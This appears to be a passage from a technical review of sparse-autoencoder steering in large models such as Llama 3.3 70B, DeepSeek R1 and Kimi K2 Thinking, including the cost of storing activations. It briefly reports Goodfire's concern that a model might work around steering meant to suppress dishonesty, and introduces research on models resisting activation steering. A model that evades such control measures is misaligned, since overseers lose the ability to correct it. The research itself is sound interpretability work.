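The best-known evidence against steering with SAEs comes from AxBench, a 2025 benchmark that used two much smaller models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Each method has to work a given concept into answers to ordinary instructions. A judge model gives 0, 1 or 2 points each for the concept, for fluency and for following the instruction. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

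$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/f + 1/i}$$

An answer with 2, 2 and 1 points scores 1.5, but a zero in any category makes the whole score zero. Gibberish therefore scores zero even if it mentions the concept often.

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) lists AxBench's results for the 9B model beside its own. Difference in means is the same method that produces a refusal direction, and LoRA fine-tunes a small set of added weights.

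| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Difference in means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE, as AxBench reported it | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, Arad and colleagues, all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, Arad and colleagues, best features | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues argue that AxBench used the wrong features for steering. Some features mainly detect a pattern in the input, while others mainly affect what the model writes next, and few do both. To tell them apart, the researchers list the 20 output words that a feature's direction favours most. They then amplify the feature while the model reads the neutral words "In my experience," and check whether the favoured words become likely. This takes only one run of the model per feature. The last row of the table gives the result after features that failed the test were removed.

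The researchers describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but part of it didn't come from the filtering. Their unfiltered scores were already well above AxBench's, and filtering raised them by 86% at layer 20 and only 21% at layer 31. The method also has to drop concepts whose features fail the test, which is a problem for users who want one of them.

In the Gemma models, features that influence the output were most common in the last third of the layers, and features in the middle scored low on both tests. Goodfire trained its dictionary on layer 50 of Llama, just before the last third. If Llama resembles Gemma, many of the dictionary's features may have little direct effect on the next word, though they could still influence a reply through later layers.

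Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, also blame the labels. They matched features to users' tags on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and kept the best matches. They also tuned the strength separately for each feature, whereas AxBench used one strength for all. With these changes, SAE steering came close to LoRA on several of the forums they tested, but prompting still performed best. They call steering "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for checking what a feature does than for use in a product.

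SAE steering has since beaten prompting on at least one narrow task. Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, had models write questions about a topic and tried to control which of seven kinds they wrote, such as questions about causes, consequences or alternatives. He collected more than 10,000 examples of each kind and measured how often each feature was active in them. From these rates, he calculated a combination of features that would push the model towards the chosen kind. On Gemma 2 9B, this steering beat prompting with an instruction for five of the seven kinds. However, Morise reports the best result over many steering strengths for each kind, which favours steering over a single fixed instruction. His method also needs thousands of examples, while prompting needs only a one-sentence instruction.

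None of these replies used a 70B model, but they make it likely that AxBench underestimated SAE steering, and that AutoSteer's results depended heavily on which features it picked and how strongly it applied them. For most everyday uses, though, prompting is still easier and safer.

### The end of Ember

In February 2026, Goodfire announced the end of its SAE demo interface and API. Neuronpedia had by then hosted the 70B dictionary for about three months. Steering had been available there since 22 November 2025, according to Neuronpedia's *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b*.

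Neuronpedia can do much of what Ember did. Users can search the labels, browse the features and enter their own text to see which features are most active, either overall or on each token. The API accepts up to four prompts at a time, with at most 256 tokens each. To steer, users choose one or more features and their strengths, and the site shows the normal and steered replies side by side. They can also fix the random seed to reproduce an output, or upload their own direction. However, Neuronpedia's *Steering* does not describe any equivalent of AutoSteer or Ember's conditional edits.

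Neuronpedia and Ember also use different scales for steering strength. Neuronpedia uses the number the user enters directly as the strength $\alpha$, and its examples for a Gemma model use 38.5 and 44, far outside Ember's usual range. If Ember's unit was each feature's highest recorded activation, converting an Ember strength of 0.5 requires knowing that maximum, and Goodfire never published the maxima. Researchers could estimate them by running the public chat logs through the model.

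How easily someone can repeat an Ember study depends on what its authors recorded. The weights of both the model and the SAE are public, so anyone with about 140 gigabytes of memory for the model can steer a feature whose number appears in the paper, once they have worked out the steering strength. This is harder if the paper gives only a label, because Neuronpedia's labels are new and the same search may lead to a different feature. Researchers can rebuild contrast search by comparing average feature activations on two sets of text, but an AutoSteer result is hard to reproduce unless the authors saved its list of edits.

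Even researchers who ran the model themselves could depend on Ember. In *Optimized Semantic Steering via Sparse Autoencoder Adapters*, Farhang, Erickson and Yue used the public files for Llama 3.1 8B and its SAE. They had Claude propose ten useful ideas for each type of test question, then used Ember's label search to find two features for each idea. Anyone with the feature numbers can reuse the same 20 features for each question type, but can't repeat the search that found them.

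Sprejer and colleagues published their code and results, so others can rescore the recorded answers with a better judge. Generating new answers is slower. The AutoSteer condition alone has 2,394 answers per model, which would take about ten hours for each model at Neuronpedia's limit of 240 steering requests an hour.

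## Two dictionaries for DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, often over thousands of tokens. In April 2025, Goodfire released two SAEs for the model, hoping to find features for the reasoning itself and not only for the subjects R1 reasons about. Goodfire steered R1 with some of these features, but the model responded in two ways that Goodfire had not seen in other models. Other researchers, studying much smaller models, have since questioned whether SAEs find features for reasoning at all.

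### The release

Goodfire trained the mathematics dictionary on R1's activations on OpenR1-Math, a large dataset of mathematical reasoning. For the general reasoning dictionary, it built and published its own dataset of about 27,300 rows. Goodfire first uploaded an incorrect version of the general SAE (labelled "logic" in the model card) and replaced it on 17 April, so copies downloaded before then are incorrect.

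In the mathematics dictionary, 128 of the 28,672 features are active on each token, or one in 224, compared with about one in 540 for Llama 3.3 70B. Goodfire's post doesn't give the width of the general dictionary, but it is probably also 28,672 features, though the L0 could differ. Goodfire's five example features have numbers up to 24,186, so the expansion factor must be greater than 3. If it were 8, there would be only a 1 in 32 chance that five features picked at random would all fall in the lower half of the numbering, as these do.

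Few people can run R1. Even at one byte per parameter, its weights take up 671 gigabytes. Goodfire therefore added databases that list the texts that most activate each feature. Someone with an ordinary computer can read these texts to see what a feature responds to, but can't test the feature on new text or use it to steer R1.

Goodfire reports that many of the features correspond to behaviours central to reasoning models. Its main example is backtracking, in which the model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another. Goodfire demonstrated steering with two features, number 22,286 ("Division") and number 15,072 ("Answer Quickly").

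### Steering after the opening words

Goodfire usually starts steering at the first token of a model's reply. This failed on R1, where steering worked only if Goodfire started it after R1 had written an opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…"

In its demonstration, Goodfire asked R1 "What is 1024 times 2?" and turned up the division feature to try to make it divide instead. Multiplying gives 2,048 and dividing gives 512, so success is easy to recognize. Goodfire tried strengths from 0 to 10, in a unit it doesn't define, and marked the ones that worked.

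The question doesn't mention division, so the steering must have caused R1 to divide. This shows that the feature can change a step in a calculation, not just the style of the response. But the demonstration doesn't show whether the steering changed R1's reasoning or made it read "times" as "divided by" and then reason as usual.

Goodfire also found that R1's attention sinks came towards the end of the opening phrase, whereas in other models it normally sees them at the very beginning of the reply. Attention sinks are tokens on which the activations are, on average, far larger than normal. The mix of active features also changed sharply where the sinks appeared, and again between the chain of thought and the final answer.

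Goodfire hypothesizes that R1 treats the opening of its reasoning as part of the prompt. More than 95% of R1's English reasoning traces begin with "Okay,", so such openings may have been too common in training for R1 to treat them as the start of its own response. The position of the attention sinks fits the hypothesis, since they would then mark the start of the reply, as they do in other models.

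The hypothesis explains why steering during the opening would have little effect, but not why steering that starts there would fail altogether. If steering continues after the opening, later tokens are steered just as they would be with a delayed start. Steering the opening must therefore interfere with the effect on later tokens. One possibility is that later tokens keep relying on the attention sinks, and that steering the opening disrupts those sinks.

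An experimenter could test the hypothesis by making R1 begin with different words. If R1 treats only its habitual phrase as part of the prompt, the sinks should move and steering should work sooner. Goodfire says it had not yet systematically investigated how often either of the two steering effects occurs, or why. Its post on Kimi K2 Thinking reports that it later steered that model in the middle of its chain of thought too.

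### Pushing a feature too far

When Goodfire strengthens a feature for dogs in an ordinary model, the model's output is increasingly about dogs until it becomes incoherent. With some features in R1, the steered behaviour appeared as the strength rose, but at higher strengths R1 went back to behaving as it would have without steering. Its output became incoherent only at still higher strengths.

Goodfire asked R1 "What is the meaning of life?" while turning up the "Answer Quickly" feature. Without steering, R1 answers in two sentences, mentioning the views of philosophers, religions and science and concluding that everyone has to find their own fulfilment. This answer is already short, so the feature mainly had to shorten the thinking before it. Goodfire tried strengths from 1 to 10 and again marked those at which steering succeeded.

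Goodfire's working hypothesis is that R1 implicitly recognizes when its activations are in a confused state, then stops and corrects course. Reasoning models often backtrack when an approach to a hard problem isn't working, so their training may reward some awareness of their own state. Goodfire warns that, if so, suppressing behaviour such as dishonesty by steering may be harder, because the model could work around the change.

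A simpler explanation, which requires no awareness, is that R1's later layers learned to respond to each feature within its normal range and may respond less to values far outside it. Goodfire had already suspected that later layers of Llama 3 8B sometimes restore a feature that a user has suppressed. One could test the two explanations at the strengths where the original behaviour returns. If R1 notices its own confusion, backtracking features should become active there, or R1 should revise its reasoning in the chain of thought. Goodfire had the tools to check this but reported no such result.

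This behavior may also not be unique to reasoning models. Llama 3.3 70B, which has no comparable reasoning training, sometimes corrects itself during steering too.

### The case for reasoning features

A feature that is active when R1 backtracks could represent the decision to abandon an approach, or just the word "wait", which reasoning models write very often when they backtrack. It is hard to tell which from a list of texts that activate the feature.

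Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, argue that SAEs do find reasoning features. They studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small Llama model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's answers. Their SAE has 65,536 features and reads layer 19 of 32. They trained it with Anthropic's recipe on a billion tokens, half from the chat logs that Goodfire used for Llama and half from R1's solutions to mathematics, science and coding problems. The SAE explains 84.2% of the variance with an L0 of 85.

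To find candidates, the researchers compared R1's reasoning with ordinary written solutions to the same problems. They chose ten words that are much more common in the reasoning and that express doubt, reflection or exploration. Then they gave each feature $i$ a score:

$$\text{ReasonScore}_i = \frac{\mu_i^{\text{near}}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{\text{near}}}\,H_i^{0.7} \;-\; \frac{\mu_i^{\text{far}}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{\text{far}}}$$

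Here $\mu_i^{\text{near}}$ is the feature's average activation from two tokens before any of the ten words to three tokens after it, and $\mu_i^{\text{far}}$ is its average everywhere else. Dividing by the sum over all features turns each average into a share. $H_i$ measures how evenly the feature responds to the ten words. It is 0 if the feature responds to only one of them and 1 if it responds to all of them equally.

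Suppose a feature accounts for 0.2% of all activation near the ten words and 0.05% elsewhere. If it responds equally to all of them, it scores 0.002 − 0.0005 = 0.0015. If it responds to only one, the first term is zero and it scores −0.0005, so features for a single word score low. But a feature that responds to any hesitant-sounding word can still score highly, even if the model isn't reconsidering anything.

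Galichin and colleagues examined the 200 highest-scoring features by hand and kept 46 that seemed to represent uncertainty, exploration or reflection. They steered each one on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. Nine raised accuracy by at least half a point, 29 changed it little, and eight lowered it by up to four points. The researchers then tested the nine best, along with one that shortened the reasoning, on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each score is the accuracy of a majority vote over four answers, and the last column gives the average length of the reasoning on the three benchmarks in the same order.

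| Feature steered | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | Thousands of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 93.2% | 50.0% | 12.4 / 3.9 / 7.9 |
| 61,104 (uncertainty) | 66.7% | 95.0% | 53.0% | 12.0 / 3.6 / 7.5 |
| 25,953 (exploration) | 60.0% | 94.2% | 53.0% | 12.8 / 4.2 / 8.1 |
| 4,395 (reflection) | 56.7% | 95.4% | 52.0% | 14.7 / 4.1 / 8.5 |
| 3,942 (shorter reasoning) | 56.7% | 93.0% | 46.5% | 11.1 / 3.4 / 6.7 |

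AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the largest gain, from 53.3% to 66.7%, amounts to four more correct answers. The gains on MATH-500 partly reflect selection, because the researchers chose the features for their performance on that benchmark. The gains on GPQA Diamond are better evidence, though they are small.

Longer reasoning can't explain all the gains, because the uncertainty feature raised accuracy on all three benchmarks while making the reasoning slightly shorter. Feature 3,942 cut the reasoning by 10% to 15%, so it resembles Goodfire's "Answer Quickly" feature. On GPQA Diamond, accuracy also fell by 3.5 points.

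Galichin and colleagues also asked whether the features existed before the reasoning training. They trained an SAE on the original Llama 3.1 8B and ordinary text, then fine-tuned it on the reasoning model, on reasoning text, or on both. They counted a feature as present if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of a feature in the new SAE. None of the 46 features was present at the start. Reasoning text alone produced 4% of them, and the reasoning model alone produced none. With both, 51% or 60% appeared, depending on which change came first. The researchers conclude that the features emerge only through reasoning training.

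This conclusion may be too strong. Ward, Lin and colleagues used the activations of a base model, which had not yet had reasoning training, to compute a direction for backtracking. Adding the direction made the corresponding reasoning model backtrack, but not the base model. At least one relevant direction therefore exists before reasoning training, and the model apparently learns to use it during that training. An SAE for the base model could miss such a direction, so its absence from the dictionary doesn't show that the model lacks it. Galichin and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison can miss features. Even the SAE fine-tuned on both the reasoning model and reasoning text missed at least 40% of the 46 features.

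### The case against

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, which first appeared in January 2026, Ma, Liang and colleagues tested such features more strictly. They required a genuine reasoning feature to be much more active on reasoning than on other text, to stay inactive on non-reasoning text that contains typical reasoning phrases, and to stay active when someone rewords the reasoning without changing its logic.

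The researchers studied six models with 2 to 12 billion parameters, including the distilled 8B model with Galichin and colleagues' own SAE. They compared two collections of written-out reasoning, one on hard mathematics problems and one on general questions, with text from the Pile. They tested 22 configurations, which varied in model, layer, reasoning dataset and method of ranking features. In each configuration, they took the 100 features whose activations differed most between the reasoning and the Pile text.

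Next, they inserted a few of each feature's most activating tokens into the ordinary text. In the 14 main configurations, this significantly raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the features. For the distilled 8B model, it did so for 77% of the features on the mathematics problems and 59% on the general questions. These counts include small effects, and the researchers classified each feature by the strongest result from several ways of inserting the tokens. The distilled model's percentages fall to 46% and 25% if only large effects are counted.

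Some features didn't respond to the inserted tokens. For a sample of these, Google's Gemini 3 Pro guessed what pattern each feature detected and looked for evidence that this pattern wasn't reasoning. It wrote ordinary text that should activate the feature, and reworded reasoning so that it should not. Ordinary text counted if it activated the feature to at least half of its maximum on the original reasoning. Reworded reasoning counted if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three examples of each kind.

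None of the 248 features from the main configurations or the 126 from the other tests were classified as genuine reasoning features. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given". On the distilled model, Gemini examined 40 features and rejected 33 with high confidence.

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why SAEs might favour such phrases. Suppose the activations during reasoning have two parts. One is a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", with size 3 along a single direction. The other varies with the content of the reasoning and has about the same overall size, but it is spread randomly over 100 directions, so it is typically about 0.3 along each. With an L1 penalty of $\lambda$ = 1 and perpendicular directions of length 1, the best sparse code shrinks every entry by 0.5 and sets any smaller than 0.5 to zero. The cue is reduced to 2.5, while about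 90% of the other entries become zero and only about 3% of the varying part's squared length remains.

The example assumes that everything in the reasoning except the cue varies randomly. If the model had one stable direction for "this approach isn't working", an SAE could keep it as easily as it keeps "wait". The argument shows that an SAE can easily represent cues, but it doesn't rule out stable directions for the reasoning itself.

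### Where the two studies disagree

Ma and colleagues used Galichin and colleagues' SAE but didn't specifically test the 46 features. Instead, they ranked the features by comparing reasoning with text from the Pile. Those texts also differ in subject and style, so the comparison probably favours features for mathematical vocabulary or a tutor's tone. However, Galichin and colleagues chose candidate features by their activity around ten particular words, so many of the 46 might fail the token test as well.

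Gemini's test is also very demanding, because a feature can track reasoning fairly well and still have a few exceptions that a determined search will find. It would help to run the same search on features that nobody disputes, such as one for volcanoes. If those failed too, we would learn more about SAE features in general than about reasoning. Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features. They leave open the possibility that a feature could respond to both a phrase and some aspect of reasoning, or that a model spreads its reasoning over many features.

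The steering results are also inconclusive. Ma and colleagues steered three features on Gemma 3 12B, and none improved accuracy. Steering one of them cut the score on GPQA Diamond from 37.9% to 13.6%. But they chose their three top-ranked features, while Galichin and colleagues screened 46 to find the ones that helped.

Ma and colleagues also argue that improved accuracy would be weak evidence that a feature represents reasoning. A feature for the word "wait" can make a model write "wait" more often, and the model may then recheck its work, which it could already do. The feature would then be useful for steering the model without representing the rechecking. Both studies could therefore be right about their own experiments: some features improve the model's answers, and many features that look like reasoning respond to its typical wording.

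### Whether either result applies to R1

Neither study tested R1 itself, and the distilled model is a poor substitute. It is dense, has about an eightieth of R1's parameters, and learned to reason by imitating R1's answers. That training might make it rely more on the wording of its reasoning than R1 does.

The two models also seem to respond differently to steering. Galichin and colleagues don't mention needing to wait for the opening words before steering, even though the distilled model also begins with "Okay, so". They tried strengths from one to eight times a feature's highest activation and settled on one to three, which changed the output without much damage. They don't report the original behaviour returning at higher strengths, but they weren't looking for that.

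The mathematical argument is weaker for R1's mathematics dictionary, which uses TopK instead of a penalty. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for TopK, but it matters only when the reasoning varies along many more directions than the SAE can use at once. In the example above, an SAE with 128 active features could keep the cue and all 100 other directions. If the variation spread over all 7,168 dimensions of R1's activations, then by their formula the SAE could keep at most 38% of the variation's squared length.

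The objection about wording still applies to Goodfire's backtracking features. It applies less to the "division" feature, because division is a concept and the feature doesn't have to be one for reasoning. Goodfire's databases allow a partial check. If the texts that most strongly activate a backtracking feature all contain "wait", it may be a feature for the word, but varied wording would make that less likely. A proper test would require running R1 on ordinary text with "wait" inserted and measuring whether the feature activates.

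## Kimi K2 Thinking and the cost of storing activations

To train an SAE on Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion parameters, Goodfire ran 3 billion tokens through the model and saved a vector of 7,168 numbers for each token. Its account of the work, published on 25 February 2026, describes the engineering in detail but contains little about the resulting dictionary. The account is still relevant to the other dictionaries, because the cost of recording and storing activations is largely why they cover so few layers.

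### Speed and size

Kimi's weights don't fit on one GPU, so Goodfire splits the model across eight. Developers of most interpretability tools were slow to support models that need several GPUs. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (Desai, Huang and Zhu, 2026) points out that existing methods work less well across several GPUs than on one.

Goodfire gives 100 tokens a second as an example speed for simple harvesting code. At that rate, 3 billion tokens would take 30 million seconds, or about 347 days. It also estimates that a simple approach would take about a week on the ten eight-GPU machines it had. That works out at roughly 500 tokens a second per machine, five times the first figure, so both are probably rough guesses.

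Activations also take up far more space than text. A token's ID needs at most four bytes, while an activation from Kimi needs 14,336 bytes at two bytes per number. The text therefore takes up at most 12 GB and its activations 43 TB. Goodfire reports about 33 TB after compression but doesn't name the method. Rounding every number to one byte would have saved half the space, so the 23% saving looks more like lossless compression.

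Goodfire says that tens of millions of tokens are enough to train a useful SAE on a smaller model, but that a model the size of Kimi needs billions. It published no experiment to support this.

### From the GPU to the disk

Goodfire modified SGLang, an open-source program that companies use to run a model for many users at once. Such programs, called inference servers, are fast because they constantly rearrange the work to keep the GPUs busy, but this makes it harder to save activations in an orderly way.

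Goodfire's first decision was to harvest activations only during prompt processing. A model generates replies one token at a time, which leaves much of a GPU's computing power idle, but it can process many tokens of existing text in parallel. Apart from small rounding differences, both methods produce the same activations, because the activations at each token depend only on the text up to that point. Goodfire could therefore prepare the text in advance, including any replies by Kimi, and feed it to the model as a prompt. The company doesn't name the text it used, and its speed figures don't include the time spent generating replies.

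The second decision was where in the model to copy the activations. Each of the eight GPUs holds a slice of the weights and calculates part of a layer's output, and then the GPUs add their parts together. If there were only two GPUs, with partial results (1, 2) and (3, −1), both would hold (4, 1) after this merge. Goodfire copies the residual stream just after a merge at the end of a layer, so it doesn't have to add the parts together itself.

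Saving one GPU's copy is then enough, so *vLLM-Lens*, an open-source tool for the rival server vLLM, saves activations from only one GPU in each group. To steer the model, however, it has to change the vector on every GPU in the group, because each GPU computes the next layer from its own copy.

Goodfire also left out support for CUDA graphs, which are recorded sequences of GPU operations that a server can replay quickly. They mainly speed up text generation, and an optional copying step is hard to add to a fixed recording.

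The model must not have to wait for the CPU or the disk, so Goodfire moves the activations in stages:

1. The GPU copies the activations into a staging buffer, a reserved part of its own memory, and carries on with the model.
2. The server adds a short record to a queue in CPU memory. The record gives the location of the copy, the tokens it belongs to and a signal that shows when the copy is complete.
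3. A separate CPU thread waits for the signal and then moves the activations to CPU memory.
4. Another thread sorts the activations by document, compresses them and writes them to disk.

At 14,000 tokens a second, each machine produces about 200 MB of activations a second for a single layer, well below the tens of gigabytes a second that connections between GPUs and CPUs can typically carry. The staging buffer is useful mainly because it keeps the GPUs from stopping at each copy. Saving all 61 layers would produce about 12 GB a second, more than the disks could easily write.

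*Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with a similar buffer. It slowed large-batch processing by only 0.4% to 6.8%. But when the model produced activations faster than the connection to the CPU could carry them, the speed fell towards that of ordinary copying, in which the model waits. Users can then slow the model down or skip some requests. Skipping is usually acceptable for SAE training, which needs a varied sample of tokens rather than every token in a document.

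Goodfire doesn't report how much its changes slowed SGLang. *vLLM-Lens* was about 20% slower than plain vLLM in a test on a 30-billion-parameter model, but eight times as fast as a standard research library.

### Matching activations to tokens

The activations are no longer separated by document when they reach the CPU, because SGLang joins tokens from different requests into one list and cuts long documents into chunks. For example, a batch might contain the last three tokens of document A, all five of document B and the first four of document C. The writing thread receives 12 vectors and has to assign the first three to A. If earlier chunks contained 8,192 tokens of A, these three are tokens 8,193 to 8,195.

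Matching activations to the wrong tokens would do little harm to the training, which shuffles the activations anyway, but it would ruin the labels. If every activation were off by one token, a feature for volcanoes would seem to respond to whatever word comes after "volcano". In *How Small Can We Go?*, Yeung (2026) shifted stored activations by one token to check his method, and the correlation between the original and shifted feature activations dropped to between 0.15 and 0.38.

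With this pipeline, each machine processed 14,000 tokens a second. Ten machines needed about six hours for the 3 billion tokens, or roughly 480 GPU-hours. At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, that would cost less than $1,500.

The run was this cheap partly because Kimi has fewer than half as many active parameters as Llama 3.3 70B, so it needs fewer than half as many operations per token. Kimi's total parameter count mainly determines how many GPUs it takes to hold the model.

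### Why releases cover one layer

For Llama 3.3 70B, recording the activations takes an estimated 14 times as much compute as training the SAE on them once. Running a model takes roughly two operations per active parameter for each token. Reaching layer 50 of 80 uses about 44 billion parameters, so it takes about 88 billion operations per token. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, because adjusting the weights takes roughly twice as much compute as calculating the output. Goodfire's SAE has 1.07 billion parameters, so training it takes about 6.4 billion operations per token.

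The table extends the estimate to all 80 layers, with an SAE of the same width for each. It leaves out the compute needed to compare tokens in the attention layers and assumes the hardware is equally efficient at both tasks.

| | Layer 50 only | All 80 layers | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the model, operations per token | 88 billion | 140 billion | 1.6 times |
| Training the SAEs, operations per token | 6.4 billion | 515 billion | 80 times |
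| Total operations per token | 94 billion | 655 billion | 7 times |
| Storage for a billion tokens | 16 TB | 1.3 PB | 80 times |

Each activation at one layer takes up about 16 KB. Covering every layer multiplies the compute by seven but the storage by 80, unless the developer collects activations from a few layers at a time and runs the model again for each group. For Kimi, activations from the same 3 billion tokens at all 61 layers would take up 2.6 PB before compression. Goodfire mainly wanted to steer these models and considers one well-chosen layer good enough for that, so it had little reason to cover the other layers.

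Demircan and colleagues could cover all 80 blocks of Llama 3 70B because they used so little data. The activations from their points game would fit in 24 GB at two bytes per number.

Large companies can afford much more storage. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes a collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models and reports storing about 20 pebibytes (22.5 PB) of activations. That is nearly 700 times what Goodfire stored for Kimi, although the largest Gemma 2 model has only 27 billion parameters. The collection covers three points in every layer of the 2B and 9B models, plus three layers of the 27B model. Activations for 8 billion tokens at a single point in the 9B model took up about 110 TB, at four bytes per number.

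Gemma Scope 2, the successor to Gemma Scope, took up about 110 PB of storage, according to Google DeepMind (2025). The technical paper of the same name (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes SAEs for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. So the storage a project needs depends much more on the number of layers and tokens than on the size of the model.

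### Storing activations or using them at once

A developer can also train the SAE while the model is running and discard each activation after use. This needs almost no disk space, and for a single SAE it takes no extra compute.

But developers usually train several SAEs to find good settings. Suppose a developer wants ten SAEs for layer 50 of Llama, each with a different sparsity penalty. With stored activations, the model runs once and the total is about 152 billion operations per token. Running the model again for each SAE takes 944 billion. Training all ten side by side during one run also takes 152 billion, but the developer would have to choose all ten penalties in advance.

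Lieberum and colleagues preferred to store activations so they could try new settings and retrain SAEs at any time. They calculated that keeping activations on disk for 10 to 100 days usually costs less than a tenth as much as regenerating them once. They would generate activations during training if disk space were limited, the disks were slow or they already knew every setting they would use. Disk speed matters because training a single SAE for Gemma 2 9B can involve reading more than a gigabyte a second.

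*CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for training a related kind of dictionary that spans many layers, supports both methods. Its developers found storing activations much more efficient when the same activations were reused several times, though storing them typically takes several terabytes.

### Smaller stores

A third option is to store fewer activations and train on them repeatedly. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, tested this mainly on Llama 3.1 8B. They kept the total amount of training fixed and varied the number of different activations. For example, an SAE could train on 1.28 billion activations once each or on 10 million activations 128 times each.

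Reconstruction improved quickly as the store of activations grew, then levelled off. The table shows the smallest store the researchers tested that came within half a percentage point of the best explained variance. The last column applies the same number of activations to one layer of Llama 3.3 70B, which they did not test.

| Features in the SAE | Best explained variance | Activations needed | Storage for Llama 3.3 70B |
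|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 65.3% | 20 million | 0.3 TB |
| 32,000 | 68.1% | 40 million | 0.7 TB |
| 64,000 | 70.3% | 80 million | 1.3 TB |
| 128,000 | 72.0% | 160 million | 2.6 TB |

Doubling the number of features roughly doubled the number of activations needed. The levelling off also appeared at other layers, in three Qwen models and with two other types of SAE. Scores for how well a language model could explain the features stayed high at every store size.

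If this pattern held for Kimi, 80 million activations would be enough for a dictionary of about 64,000 features. One eight-GPU machine could record that many in about an hour and a half. Goodfire collected almost 40 times as many. But the largest models in the study had 8 billion parameters, and Goodfire may be right that larger models need more varied data.

A small store also misses rare concepts. A feature active on one token in 100 million has a 45% chance of never appearing in a random sample of 80 million tokens, but would appear about 30 times in 3 billion. Such features barely affect explained variance, which fits Ghosh and colleagues' results.

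Developers can also store each number less precisely. Yeung tested this by training an SAE on activations stored at four bytes per number, then training it again on rounded versions. He counted how many of the original features reappeared, meaning that the new SAE had a feature with almost the same activations on the same text (a correlation above 0.9). These are the results for GPT-2 small, a model with about 124 million parameters:

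| Change before retraining | Original features that reappeared |
|---|---|
| One number in a million changed by the smallest possible amount | 70.5% |
| Two bytes (16 bits) per number | 60.6% |
| 4 bits per number, after rescaling each coordinate | about 38% |
| Same activations, different random seed | 23.0% |
| 4 bits per number, without rescaling | 15.6% |

In the first row, almost imperceptible changes to the data remove nearly 30% of the features, which shows how unstable SAE training is. By comparison, the loss from two-byte storage looks much less serious than it would alone. Yeung therefore compares each method's effect with that of changing the random seed, which researchers usually accept as harmless.

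Without rescaling, 4-bit storage fails because a few coordinates are always much larger than the rest. Suppose an activation contains 100, 1 and −2, and the format can store only whole numbers from −7 to 7. Each step must be worth about 14 to represent 100, so 1 and −2 become zero. Yeung avoids this by first subtracting each coordinate's average and dividing by its typical spread.

With both savings, storing 80 million activations from each of Llama 3.3 70B's 80 layers at 4 bits per number would take about 26 TB, less than Goodfire stored for one layer of Kimi. The compute needed to train 80 SAEs would remain. Nobody has tested the two savings together, and Yeung's larger model had only 1.4 billion parameters.

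### What the Kimi dictionary showed

Goodfire reports that it found interesting representations in Kimi with the SAE and could use them to steer the model. It says it could also turn features up and down while Kimi was reasoning. The post illustrates this with a few images but gives no measurements.

Mark Bissell of Goodfire gave a fuller demonstration in a February 2026 episode of the Latent Space podcast, *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*. He asked Kimi to find out why the SGLang code was slow. While it was working, he turned on feature 43,205, which Goodfire had linked to Gen Z slang. After a short delay, Kimi began to use slang in both its reasoning and its replies, such as "Yo, this code is actually insane, bro." It could still use its tools to look through the code.

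Tool calls have to follow an exact format, so the fact that Kimi's still worked suggests that the steering did no drastic damage. But Bissell did not test whether Kimi solved the problem as well as it would have without steering. The pirate demonstration on Llama showed that steered answers can sound coherent and still be false. The slang also changed the wording of Kimi's reasoning, but that is not evidence that the reasoning steps changed.

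Bissell mentioned other features but didn't demonstrate them, including one that makes Kimi more concise and some that affect which programming languages it uses. These could be more useful than the slang feature. He described the demonstration as hastily built and fragile.

Goodfire argues that steering the reasoning matters because prompts generally change a model's answers but not its underlying reasoning, but it doesn't compare steering with prompting. An obvious test would be to ask Kimi to think in slang and see whether its reasoning changes. In the same episode, Myra Deng, Goodfire's head of product, said that steering through the company's first API had not worked as well as prompting and fine-tuning.

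The demonstration also leaves open whether Kimi shares R1's resistance to steering during its opening words, because Bissell turned the feature on later.

One feature is numbered 43,205, so the dictionary probably has at least that many features and an expansion factor of at least 6. That would make it at least 50% wider than R1's mathematics dictionary. The number of layers Goodfire steered is less clear. The episode's notes mention several, but Goodfire's post describes activations from only one. These could both be correct, since Goodfire could have learned a direction at one layer and added it to nearby layers too.

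Goodfire has not published the type of SAE, its L0, any measure of reconstruction or the feature labels. Its post also omits the modified SGLang code and any explanation of how the steering works. Other researchers can now attempt something similar without that code. *vLLM-Lens* can record and steer activations in Kimi K2.5, a later version of the model, and ran three lie detectors on 371 samples in under five minutes with 16 GPUs. Because Kimi K2 Thinking's weights are public, researchers could train their own SAE on it, but they still couldn't check feature 43,205, because a new SAE would number its features differently and might not have a matching one.

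## Llama 3.3 70B correcting itself while being steered

When researchers steer Llama 3.3 70B with a feature unrelated to the question, it often answers off topic. Occasionally it stops partway, writes something like "Wait, I made a mistake!" and returns to the question while the steering is still on. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), most of them at AE Studio, call this endogenous steering resistance in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*. They used Goodfire's dictionary to distract the model and to look for features that cause it to correct itself.

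### The experiment

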